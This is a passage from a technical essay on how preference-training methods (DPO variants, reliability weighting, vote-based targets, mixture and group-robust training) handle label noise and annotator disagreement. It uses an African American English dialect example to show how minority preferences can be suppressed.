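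Estimates of how many labels are wrong depend on treating disagreement as error. *ROPO* (2024) counts both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise and cites rates of 20% to 40%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices between chatbot answers, though it acknowledges that such choices are subjective. Some of the flagged labels are surely mistakes, but the 39% figure can't show how many.

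Two annotators with identical tastes who each independently mislabel a fifth of pairs will still disagree on about a third of them, so a disagreement rate is not the same as a flip rate.

### Two corrections with opposite effects

Let $L(w,l)$ be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair, and $L(l,w)$ the loss on the same pair with its label reversed. If a developer estimates that a share $e$ of the labels are flips, one option is the *conservative* loss, cDPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to Eric Mitchell:

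$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-e)\,L(w,l) + e\,L(l,w)$$

Chowdhury and colleagues propose a different loss, *robust* DPO or rDPO:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

The important difference is the sign in the middle. Suppose a dataset holds many votes on one pair, and a share $q$ of them favour answer A. Collecting the terms, as for ordinary DPO, gives the preference for A at which training settles:

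$$\text{cDPO: } (1-2e)\,q + e \qquad\qquad \text{rDPO: } \frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

The formula for the cDPO result also describes how random flips change a true share, so cDPO acts like a second round of flips and makes the model less confident, while rDPO undoes the first round. In the earlier example, 20% flips turned a true share of 60% into 56%. With $e = 0.2$, cDPO trains the model toward 53.6% and rDPO toward 60%. Chowdhury and colleagues call their loss *unbiased* because, averaged over random flips, it equals the DPO loss on the true labels.

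The two losses also behave differently when each pair has only one label. The table shows how strongly each pushes the model towards the labelled winner when $e = 0.1$:

| Model's implied preference for the labelled winner | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.14 |

cDPO stops at 90% and pushes back beyond that point, so it gives the model a finite target where DPO has none. The push from rDPO never falls below 0.125. It is the better correction on average over many labels, but it commits the model more firmly to any single label, including a wrong one.

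Chowdhury and colleagues tested cDPO and rDPO on a task where they knew the true preferences. They trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using labels from a sentiment classifier after flipping 40% of them. After 1,000 training steps, the reviews scored an average of 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO. The rDPO score matched that of DPO trained on unflipped labels.

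On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the flip rate is unknown, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1, which best predicted the labels on held-out pairs. With a Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters, rDPO improved the win rate by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and cDPO by 39.2%. But choosing the flip rate this way can't detect a leaning shared by all annotators, because the held-out labels have the same leaning.

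rDPO did less well in later comparisons. When Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a public dataset without adding label flips, rDPO scored 37.3% on their main benchmark, compared with 40.8% for plain DPO.

Readers comparing such results also need to check which formula a paper used. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the cDPO formula under the name rDPO. It reports a score for "rDPO" one point above DPO's on Llama 3, but that score is for cDPO if the experiment used the formula as printed.

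### Flip rates that vary between pairs

A single flip rate is implausible, since annotators probably make more mistakes on long or confusing answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* therefore introduces Flipping-Aware DPO, or FA-DPO, which estimates a separate rate $e_i$ for each pair. Its loss is

$$-\log\big[(1-e_i)\,p_i + e_i\,(1-p_i)\big]$$

where $p_i$ is the model's implied chance that the labelled winner is truly better. A small logistic model estimates $e_i$ from three kinds of clue: the lengths of the answers, how probable the language model finds them, and their implicit scores. For each, it uses the average of the two answers and the size of the gap between them. Training first fits this estimator using the partly trained language model, then alternates between the two.

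As $e_i$ approaches 0.5, the pair loses its influence on the model. Above 0.5, the model learns from the opposite of the recorded label.

This works well when the flips follow such clues. With 40% of labels flipped according to a formula of this kind, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO correctly predicted 70.8% of clean test labels, compared with 51.9% for DPO, 53.9% for cDPO and 47.7% for rDPO. With no added flips, FA-DPO still scored higher than DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), perhaps because the original data already contained errors.

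Dialect exposes a weakness in the method. Suppose 34% of votes favour the dialect answer, as in the earlier example where dialect speakers made up a tenth of the pool. The flip rate could be 10% and the true share 30%:

$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.1 = 0.34$$

But a 90% flip rate on these pairs would also produce 34% if the true share were the dialect speakers' own 70%. The votes fit both explanations perfectly, so choosing between them requires other information. FA-DPO relies heavily on the language model for this, and the paper's proof that the estimated flip rates converge assumes that the model's preferences are already accurate. A model that starts out favouring the standard variety will probably lead the method to the first explanation.

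Using text probability to estimate flip rates could make this worse. *When Human Preferences Flip* does so because people find improbable text harder to understand. Language models also assign lower probability to AAE than to equivalent standard text, so the estimator could assign dialect pairs an unusually high flip rate. If that rate were 30%, the inferred share for the dialect answer would fall from 34% to 10%.

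### Flip rates that vary between annotators

Some annotators are more careful than others, and RE-PO tries to find out which. It gives each annotator $k$ a *reliability* $\eta_k$, the probability that their label is the true one. Nobody knows the true labels, so the method uses *expectation-maximisation*, a standard statistical technique that alternates between guessing hidden facts and refitting the model to those guesses:

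1. Every annotator starts with the same reliability, 0.9 in the main experiments.
2. For each label, the method calculates a confidence $w_i$ that the label is correct, from the annotator's reliability and the model's implied preference $p_i$ for the labelled winner:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}$$

3. The language model trains on the recorded label with weight $w_i$ and on its reverse with weight $1-w_i$.
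4. Each annotator's reliability moves towards the average confidence in their recent labels, and the loop returns to step 2.

Suppose an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 picks B on the bread pair. If the model still gives A and B equal chances, confidence in the vote is 0.9. If the model gives B a 20% chance, confidence falls to 0.69. At 5%, it falls to 0.32, so the vote for B counts mainly as a vote for A.

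Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, whose training data include labels from 227 identified annotators. They evaluated the models with AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. For Llama 3 8B, this rate rose from 36.7% with DPO to 41.1% with RE-PO, and for Mistral 7B it rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. The gains were similar with a second AI judge.

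The size of the gain probably depends on tuning. In a separate experiment on data without annotator identities, RE-PO beat DPO by 7.0 points with the chosen settings but by only 1.6 to 4.9 points with the other settings the researchers tried. An AI judge's approval also doesn't show whether the annotators who lost influence would prefer the new model.

Most of the 227 annotators ended with a reliability score close to 1, but a minority scored much lower. Cao and colleagues call this minority noisy. They also say that scores fell for annotators whose labels consistently disagreed with the model's developing preferences, which describes more exactly what the score measures.

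RE-PO was tested on copies of a dataset with random errors planted in them, and its estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, so it can detect carelessness. The test didn't include a consistent minority preference, so it doesn't show whether RE-PO would mistake one for carelessness.

### What a low reliability score means for a lone dialect speaker

Suppose one AAE speaker works among many annotators who don't speak the dialect, and always picks the AAE answer when a pair offers one. The model has learned mainly from the others and gives that answer a 20% chance. On all other pairs, it gives this annotator's choice an 80% chance. If those figures stay fixed, the speaker's reliability settles at a level that depends on the work the developer assigns:

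| Share of the speaker's pairs that involve dialect | Reliability | Effect on the speaker's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 1 | All count in full |
| 35% | 0.75 | All lose influence |
| 50% | 0.5 | None has any influence |
| 80% or more | 0 | All count in reverse |

The same person, voting the same way, can be scored as perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. The penalty also applies to the dialect speaker's votes on ordinary questions, where they agreed with everyone else. A developer who gave the speaker more dialect pairs, to use their knowledge, would lower their score.

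A real training run would not match this calculation exactly, because the model's preferences change as it learns. If several speakers judged the dialect pairs, the model could learn from them, and their scores might recover. The calculation applies when speakers remain a small minority of the people judging those pairs.

A low score can therefore result from either carelessness or a settled preference for AAE answers. Showing the annotator the same pairs again would help distinguish the two, but developers can do that only if they know who gave each label. Xu and colleagues note that HelpSteer2 was first released with only average scores, though an update added the individual scores.

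### Majority votes and unanimity

Majority voting is the simplest way to remove errors, and it works well if disagreement is in fact error. If all annotators share the same preference and each votes for it 80% of the time, the majority vote of five annotators matches that preference 94% of the time.

With the mixed pool, the same procedure moves the result further from the dialect speakers' view. When each vote has a 34% chance of going to the dialect answer, a panel of five picks that answer only 22% of the time. Fewer than 1% of such panels would have a majority of dialect speakers.

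A stricter filter keeps only the pairs on which all five annotators agree. It discards 87% of the pairs, and the dialect answer wins 3.5% of those that remain.

The table compares these remedies on a large set of similar pairs, assuming that the model learns one overall preference from them:

| Treatment of the votes | Dialect answer's share | What DPO favours at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect speakers' votes only | 70% | Dialect answer, by a factor of 4,800 |
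| Every vote in the mixed pool | 34% | Standard answer, by 760 |
| cDPO with $e = 0.1$ | 37% | Standard answer, by 190 |
| rDPO with $e = 0.1$ | 30% | Standard answer, by 4,800 |
| Majority of five | 22% | Standard answer, by about 320,000 |
| Unanimous panels of five | 3.5% | Standard answer, by about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |

Only cDPO moves towards the dialect speakers. It pulls every share towards one half, so it can never turn a minority into a majority. A higher flip rate makes rDPO more extreme. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates a flip rate of 39% for HH-RLHF, and at that rate the inferred share for the dialect answer is negative. The loss then has no minimum and keeps pushing the model towards the standard answer throughout training.

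Chua and colleagues object that whenever several answers are valid, the rule for combining votes determines which ones the model can still learn from. Here, a majority vote would leave few examples of good dialect answers, and a unanimity filter would leave almost none.

Sun and colleagues take a milder approach, keeping the close pairs but reducing their influence. In their example, someone asks how to relieve stress at work and gets two reasonable answers, to go hiking at weekends or to stretch during breaks. The answers score 0.9 and 0.8, and the method treats such a narrow gap as a sign of possible noise. On the bread pair, weaker training would help preserve the model's starting preference, which is harmless only if that preference was acceptable.

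### Curating millions of pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) got the best results for filtering in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, working over about nine months, checked a small part of the data, and AI models labelled more of it using the human-checked pairs as examples. For the remaining millions, the researchers kept a pair if its label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked data, and with either another reward model or a group of AI judges.

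The resulting reward model has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8%. Filtering was essential, since adding 12 million uncurated pairs in an early version of the project brought almost no improvement. Reversing the labels on some of the discarded pairs and returning the pairs to the training data improved the scores further, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong.

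Curation also made the model less sensitive to style. On items from one benchmark where the correct answer has a plainer style than the wrong one, the new model got 86.5% right, compared with 54.0% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Filtering can evidently weaken a shared bias towards attractive presentation when one answer is correct and the other isn't.

Liu and colleagues also report a reason to avoid conflicting labels even when both sides are sincere. In early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of opposing preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. A plausible explanation is that opposite labels cancel each other. If half the annotators prefer AAE answers and half prefer standard ones, dialect no longer helps the model predict which answer wins. If the winning answers happen to contain more bullet points, layout becomes the most useful clue left.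 The researchers considered this finding too little studied for the main paper and gave no figures. They also found that a written description of what each pair was meant to reward helped avoid the problem, so removing one side may be unnecessary.

Liu and colleagues' filter would probably remove the minority side of a dialect disagreement. They list conflicting preferences between groups of annotators as one source of inconsistency, and they designed the pipeline to correct or down-weight labels that contradict the human-checked reward model. Annotators followed guidelines written for each pair and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail to capture minority preferences, and that some discarded pairs were neither incorrect nor useless.

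### The case for removing errors

The strongest argument for this approach is that some labels are plainly wrong, and training on them helps nobody. RE-PO gives a clear example from a task that asked only for a number from 1 to 14 to classify a text about a film. Both answers began with the correct number, 13, but the rejected one added a short explanation, while the chosen one continued with a long series of invented problems and classified some of them wrongly. RE-PO estimated about a 4% chance that the label was correct, and it is hard to see the choice as a minority taste that deserves protection.

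Removing such labels matters most when the errors mostly go in one direction, because more data won't average them out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers leaned towards judging texts harmless, and they argue that standard noise models handle this pattern especially poorly.

How a developer identifies errors matters for dialect. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues asked annotators to recheck labels in three ways. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the reward model's average score rose by 0.4 points. Giving them descriptions of what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and a full procedure that included search engines and AI tools raised it to 3.2. Most of the benefit came from giving annotators better evidence, which counting votes can't provide.

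Evidence of this kind can also overrule a majority. For example, a linguist can correct annotators who take habitual "be" for a mistake. If another answer read "Yeast be working fast in the cold", a developer could use a cookery book to confirm that the claim was false and remove any votes for it without taking a position on the dialect.

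## Training on the disagreement instead of removing it

Annotators can't look up whether an answer should be in AAE or standard English, as they could a factual question such as whether yeast works fast in the cold. Several methods therefore keep the votes on both sides and train on the split. The simplest use only the number of votes for each answer. Others need data on how strongly annotators felt, which votes came from the same person, or which group that person belongs to.

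### Counting the votes

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replace the single label with an estimate of how a much larger group would vote. The name stands for vote-based preference optimisation. If the first answer has $n_1$ votes and the second has $n_2$, the estimated share for the first is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{n_1 + c}{n_1 + n_2 + 2c}$$

The constant $c$ adds $c$ imaginary votes for each answer, so that a few real votes can't produce an extreme estimate. With $c = 1$, a vote of 101 to 9 gives 0.91 and a vote of 15 to 14 gives 0.52. The method uses this estimate as the vote share in the split-vote loss from earlier. The two-to-one vote on the bread pair gives $\hat{p} = 0.6$. At β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the ratio of A's probability to B's has risen by a factor of 58, whereas a majority label would set no finite target for that ratio.

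Cho and colleagues tested the method on comments from the discussion site Reddit, where readers vote for comments they like. An AI judge compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training:

| Method | Win rate, Pythia 2.8B | Win rate, LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.9% | 42.1% |
| cDPO with $e = 0.3$ | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| DPO with vote counts | 53.4% | 51.8% |

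The half-point gain on Pythia is well within the margin of error. The gain on LLaMA is large, but DPO had made that model worse. cDPO, which softens every label equally, recovered about two thirds of the difference, so much of the benefit seems to come from having finite targets at all. Reddit votes are also an awkward measure of disagreement, because the same reader can vote for both comments.

Soft targets don't change the mix of annotators who voted. If 34 of 100 votes in the mixed pool go to the dialect answer, $\hat{p}$ is still 0.34, and the loss favours the standard answer by a factor of about 660, compared with 760 for the raw votes.

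More elaborate ways of combining votes can reduce a minority's influence further. In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) convert each vote into a range of values and combine the ranges into a soft target. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, their model matched the annotators 90% of the time, against 79.5% for DPO trained on majority votes. They also report that the method preserves minority preferences better. But it ranks annotators by closeness to the consensus and, with the published settings, gives most of the weight to the middle of that ranking. One dissenter among four annotators gets about 7% of the weight, compared with 25% in a plain average.

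### Estimating how divided people are about an answer

An even vote can mean that everybody finds two answers about equally good, or that two camps each feel strongly. An ordinary reward model gives the answers nearly equal scores in both cases. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a mean $m$ and a variance $v$ for each answer, in four steps:

1. Treat each annotator's score for an answer as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
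2. Work out the distribution of the difference between the two scores:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(m_A - m_B,\; v_A + v_B - 2\rho\sqrt{v_A v_B}\big)$$

3. Count a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. This gives a predicted share for each kind of vote.
4. Adjust the model until the predicted shares are close to the real ones.

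The correlation $\rho$ allows for annotators scoring similar answers alike, and training sets it higher when more of them called a tie.

If the two bread answers have equal means and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of votes will be ties. If the standard deviation is 3 instead, it predicts 13% ties and 31% strong preferences on each side.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models could identify divisive pairs. They measured this with the *AUROC*, the chance that a model rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which people agreed. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a smaller gap between the model's scores for the two responses as a sign of division.

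| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each rating from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, even when they trained on every vote. Keeping the votes is therefore not enough if the model cannot represent disagreement. The mean-and-variance model did better without losing accuracy, but its AUROC of 0.615 means it still gets the order wrong 38% of the time.

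Such a model is more useful for shortlisting prompts to review. Zhang and colleagues used their best one, which predicts the full range of ratings, to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, and read the 50 predicted to be most divisive. In 21 of them, one model complied and another refused, and the judge favoured compliance every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, one model asked the user for clarification, and the judge preferred the other answer five times.

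### Fixing the scale of disagreement

A model can't determine means or variances if it learns only from which answer won. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Zhang and colleagues set the scale by assigning numbers to slight and strong preferences, which requires votes that record how strong each preference is.

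Fang and colleagues instead add two *anchors*, which are fixed levels of quality $t_1 < t_2$, such as "acceptable" and "good". If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the chances that an answer passes each level, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the matching points on the standard normal curve, then

$$\sqrt{v} = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad m = t_1 + z_1\sqrt{v}$$

If "acceptable" is set at 0 and "good" at 1, and half of annotators call each bread answer good, both answers have a mean of 1. If 84% find the standard answer acceptable and 69% find the AAE answer acceptable, their standard deviations are 1 and 2. A direct vote between the two answers would split evenly and show neither the mean nor the standard deviations.

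The theorem assumes that opinions of each answer follow a normal distribution. More importantly, unlike in the bread example, another reward model or an AI judge supplied the anchor labels in the experiments. Each answer got one position on the quality scale, so these labels contain no disagreement between people.

A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref reached 71.7% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench with Bradley–Terry and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. On PPE-P, a second benchmark, the Bradley–Terry version scored 59.3% and at least two of the three anchored versions scored lower. The Bradley–Terry version didn't receive the anchor labels, which came from stronger models, so some of the gain on RewardBench may come from those models' knowledge.

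A developer also has to decide how to use the variance. Fang and colleagues tried choosing answers by a low quantile of their predicted scores, which penalises uncertainty, and found that this selected better answers according to a separate reward model. But this method could also steer a system away from AAE whenever annotators disagree about it. The standard and AAE answers in the bread example have equal mean scores, but at the 10th percentile the standard answer scores −0.28 and the AAE answer −1.56.

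### Finding groups from people's choices

If the data record which votes came from the same annotator, a developer can look for groups without asking about anyone's background. An and Du describe a family of methods that infer hidden types of annotator and train a policy for each. They use expectation-maximisation, the same technique that RE-PO uses to estimate reliability:

1. Start with several copies of the model, one for each supposed type, and a guess at how common each type is.
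2. Estimate the chance that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$ from how well copy $k$ predicts their choices:

$$g_{ik} = \frac{w_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice}_{ij})}{\sum_l w_l \prod_j P_l(\text{choice}_{ij})}$$

3. Train each copy with DPO on everyone's pairs, giving annotator $i$'s votes the weight $g_{ik}$.
4. Set each type's share $w_k$ to the average of its $g_{ik}$, and return to step 2.

Suppose one copy gives dialect answers a 70% chance of winning, the other gives them 30%, and the first copy describes a tenth of annotators. An annotator who picks one dialect answer has a 21% chance of belonging to that tenth. The chance is 59% after picking four out of five, and 95% after eight out of ten. The method therefore needs several relevant votes from each person, which a dataset with few dialect pairs won't have.

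RE-PO would have scored the same annotator as less reliable, but a mixture can treat their consistency as evidence of a different type.

The types may not correspond to dialects, however. Length divides annotators more often than anything else in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, so a two-type mixture might separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones. In simulations for *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a study of models' own preferences, a similar method recovered the true groups except when random noise dominated or when there were many groups with closely related preferences. AAE speakers and other annotators probably agree on most ordinary questions, so they would be harder to separate if the data also contained many other groups.

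Training a full model for each type also takes a lot of compute. *MoPLEx* (2026) uses *adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights, so all the types can share one base model.

### Protecting a known group

If annotators state their dialect, the developer can train on the groups directly. *Group-robust* training replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is worst off:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

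*TPO* (2026) describes this as minimising the loss on the least favourable mixture of groups. In practice, according to *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), training alternates between updating the model and giving more weight to groups with high loss, with an adjustment to avoid disadvantaging small groups.

In the earlier mixed pool, 70% of AAE speakers and 30% of other annotators choose the dialect answer. The two groups' losses are equal when the model's implied preference is 50%, and moving away from 50% in either direction raises one group's loss. Training therefore settles at 50%, whether AAE speakers make up half the pool or 1% of it. As with an even vote, a model that strongly favored standard English before this training still does afterward.

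The rule behaves differently if 35% of speakers and 10% of others choose the dialect answer. At an implied preference of 35%, the speakers' loss is 0.65 and the others' loss is 0.49. The speakers' loss can't go lower, because it comes from their disagreement with each other. They remain the worst-off group, so training settles on their preference and the other annotators have no influence. A group's loss can be high because the model fits the group poorly or merely because its members are divided, and the rule treats both cases the same.

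### Matching the spread of opinion

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train small models on conflicting answers to survey questions, and tracked how far the chosen answer's implicit score exceeded the rejected answer's. This lead grew when the chosen answer expressed the majority view. When the chosen answer expressed the least common view, it scored below the rejected answer, and the gap widened as training continued.

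When two sides prefer different responses in the same pair, a single set of scores can't favor both choices. If one side's preferred response scores higher, the other side's must score lower by the same amount.

Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), avoids the conflict by adding a *belief* $b$, the opinion that explains a person's choice. The model first states a belief and then writes an answer that fits it:

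$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_b p_\theta(b \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, b)$$

The loss has two terms, one for each stage. The first trains the model to give each belief a probability close to its share in the group. The second is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt. "The EU is doing a good job on climate change" and "The EU is doing a bad job" can then both be preferred answers without conflict, because each is preferred under a different belief.

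For questions with American survey data, Yao and colleagues measured the distance between the model's beliefs and the real distribution, where 0 is a perfect match. With Pythia 2.8B, this distance was 0.122 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.352 after DPO and 0.068 after GDPO. GDPO also increased the lead for both majority and minority answers. However, GPT-3.5 wrote the dialogues, and the method needs data that state each belief. It also needs a separate model for each group, so it represents disagreement within a group rather than between groups.

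For the bread question, the belief could be "this user wants an answer in AAE". If 35% of AAE speakers want that, GDPO would aim for a model that answers in AAE 35% of the time. Matching proportions this way is better suited to simulating public opinion than to answering a question about bread. If the model can't tell which speakers want AAE, about 55% of speakers would get the variety they want, compared with 65% if it always answered in standard English.

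### Can a 60/40 vote reveal its own cause?

Choosing among these methods requires knowing what kind of disagreement the data contain. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two answers can't supply that knowledge. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and define three quantities for a pair:

- $\mu$ is the average vote, which is 0.2 for a 60/40 split.
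- $\tau$ is the variance between annotators' own long-run averages, so it measures lasting disagreement.
- $\alpha$ is the share of responses that would have been "no preference" if the form had allowed it.

The votes determine $\mu$ and nothing else. Any values of the other two fit equally well as long as

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu| \quad\text{and}\quad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

For a 60/40 split, $\alpha$ can be anything up to 0.8, and $\tau$ can be anything up to 0.96 if there are no hidden ties. The table gives four populations that would all produce the same votes, and what two extra tests would find:

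| Who produced the 60/40 split | A person's vote changes on a repeat | Responses of "no preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always want A and 40% always want B | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always want A and 80% never mind | 40% | 80% |
| Everyone is indifferent 80% of the time and otherwise picks A | 48% | 80% |

In every row, two different people disagree 48% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between this rate and the rate at which people disagree with themselves is exactly $\tau/2$. Asking the same person again therefore helps measure lasting disagreement, while a "no preference" option measures hidden ties. Both are needed to distinguish all four rows.

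The proof assumes that people settle forced ties with a fair coin. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines instead suggest slightly preferring the shorter answer, which is A in the bread pair. If every annotator followed that advice, a 60% vote for A could come entirely from people who had no preference. The result for repeats also assumes that, once a person's type is known, their second vote doesn't depend on their first. Anyone who remembers their earlier answer would therefore make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

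The amount of data needed is another obstacle. Their bound requires about 15,000 repeated judgements and 61,000 ordinary votes to guarantee the right diagnosis of one pair with 95% confidence, when both quantities are at least 0.1 from the developer's cutoffs. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer were enough in their simulations, but real projects would have to pool many similar pairs.

Even a perfect measurement of $\tau$ wouldn't show whether annotators hold different values or just read the instructions differently, as Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge.

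### What it takes to identify the groups

Knowing that people differ consistently doesn't tell us what each group wants. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) argue that learning this requires *ternary* preferences, meaning rankings of three answers rather than choices with a tie option. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarises their theorem as showing that pairwise choices can't identify the distribution of preferences when annotators' types are unknown, so rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

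Suppose there is a third bread answer, C, written in standard English with a friendly opening. In one population, half the people rank the answers A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A. In another, half rank them C, A, B and half B, A, C. Every pairwise vote is 50/50 in both populations, but the best compromise is C in the first and A in the other, because that answer is everyone's second choice. Full rankings show this difference because they link several choices by the same person.

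Pairwise votes can identify two groups under stricter assumptions. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) cites a proof that this works for nearly all possible scores if each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model and the data compare at least five items with one another. Most preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, so they don't meet the five-item condition. *MoPLEx* tries to address this by having the base model write extra answers and ranking those too.

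Shirali and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether a developer can find the single policy with the highest average score across types. Their results depend on what the data contain:

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Anonymous votes | No method can learn the ranking of answers by average score |
| Two votes from each person | DPO can be partly corrected |
| A vote from every type on every pair | A modified DPO loss finds the right policy, but learns only from unanimous pairs |

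The first result holds for two or more types and two or more answers, if choice probabilities change smoothly with the scores. It extends an earlier proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which assumed that each person always picks the better answer.

The partial correction uses the fact that average votes hide differences between types. If $h$ is the average lead of one answer and $V$ is the variance of that lead across types, the share of votes is approximately

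$$\sigma(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. DPO uses only the first term. Shirali and colleagues estimate $V$ from how often one person's two votes go the same way, then fit the whole expression. The approximation is good when types differ moderately and poor when they differ a lot. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) finds that no fixed number of repeats per person removes the problem completely, since two populations can produce the same data and still have opposite rankings by average benefit.

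The third result assumes that the types are equally common and follow Bradley–Terry models. When a panel has one member of each type, the odds that it unanimously picks A rather than B are $e$ raised to the sum of the types' leads, so one can calculate the average lead from unanimous votes. For example, if one dialect speaker picks the dialect answer 70% of the time and one non-speaker picks it 30% of the time, their unanimous votes split evenly between the two answers. The unanimity filter described earlier instead used random panels, in which non-speakers usually outnumbered dialect speakers.

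Using only unanimous panels wastes a great deal of data. Suppose three types each gain 3 units from A and two each gain 10 from B, as in the earlier example of strong minority preferences. The unanimous votes correctly favour B, but only about one panel in 9,400 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss must discard all other panels to find the right policy if it depends on the answers only through their probabilities under the model and the reference model.

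They tested the method with Llama 3 8B and three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium texts. The trained policy agreed with the true average on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for DPO. However, they redrew the simulated votes for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be very expensive with real annotators. For practical use, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, relabeling the data and running ordinary DPO. This uses all the votes but requires knowing the types.

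### One policy, several policies or one that adapts

This mathematics doesn't determine how many different answers the model should give. Shirali and colleagues defend a single policy for cases where the developer can't observe a user's type, or where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than taste. They favour averaging the types' scores but call the choice of target a social and policy question, since a developer might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang caution in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that standard methods may not satisfy users even on average when those users differ.

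For the bread question, the best arrangement depends on how many AAE speakers want an answer in AAE. The table gives the share of speakers who would get the variety they want, assuming that each has a settled preference:

| How the model answers AAE questions | If 70% want AAE | If 35% want AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Always in standard English | 30% | 65% |
| In each variety as often as speakers want it | 58% | 55% |
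| Always in the variety most speakers want | 70% | 65% |
| In the variety each speaker has asked for | 100% | 100% |

A separate policy for AAE speakers helps a lot in the first case but not at all in the second, because most speakers there want the same variety as everyone else. Only a model that adapts to the individual helps in both cases, and many Black Americans in the survey described earlier wanted to control the switch themselves. The 100% is an upper limit because some users will never find a setting or bother to change it.

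### The risk of stereotyping

A system that adapts without asking has to guess. It might infer from "when it be cold" that the user speaks AAE, is therefore Black, and therefore wants an answer in AAE. Any of these inferences can be wrong. People quote others, write song lyrics and pick up features of dialects they didn't grow up with. The last inference would be wrong for 65% of speakers in the second column of the table. Even a correct guess can offend a user who didn't expect a machine to draw conclusions about their race.

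One reply is to infer preferences from a person's choices instead of their dialect, as mixture methods do. An AAE speaker who keeps choosing answers in standard English would then get answers in standard English. This is fairer to individuals, but a new user has made no choices yet, and any guess based on their first message would again depend on their dialect. The inferred preference types may also match dialect closely, even if nobody labels them that way.

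Another reply is that refusing to adapt also involves an assumption, that everyone is content with standard English. This is a good argument against treating the standard variety as neutral, but it doesn't justify guessing someone's identity, because a wrong guess may do more harm than an answer they find slightly formal.

The objection is weaker against group-robust training, which uses the dialects that annotators reported and doesn't need to classify users. But it can still apply to ordinary DPO. When AAE speakers' labels teach a model to answer AAE prompts in AAE, the model makes the same inference from dialect to preference. A developer can avoid this inference by giving everyone the same default and changing it only when a user asks, but still has to choose the default.

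## Asking a better question of the right people

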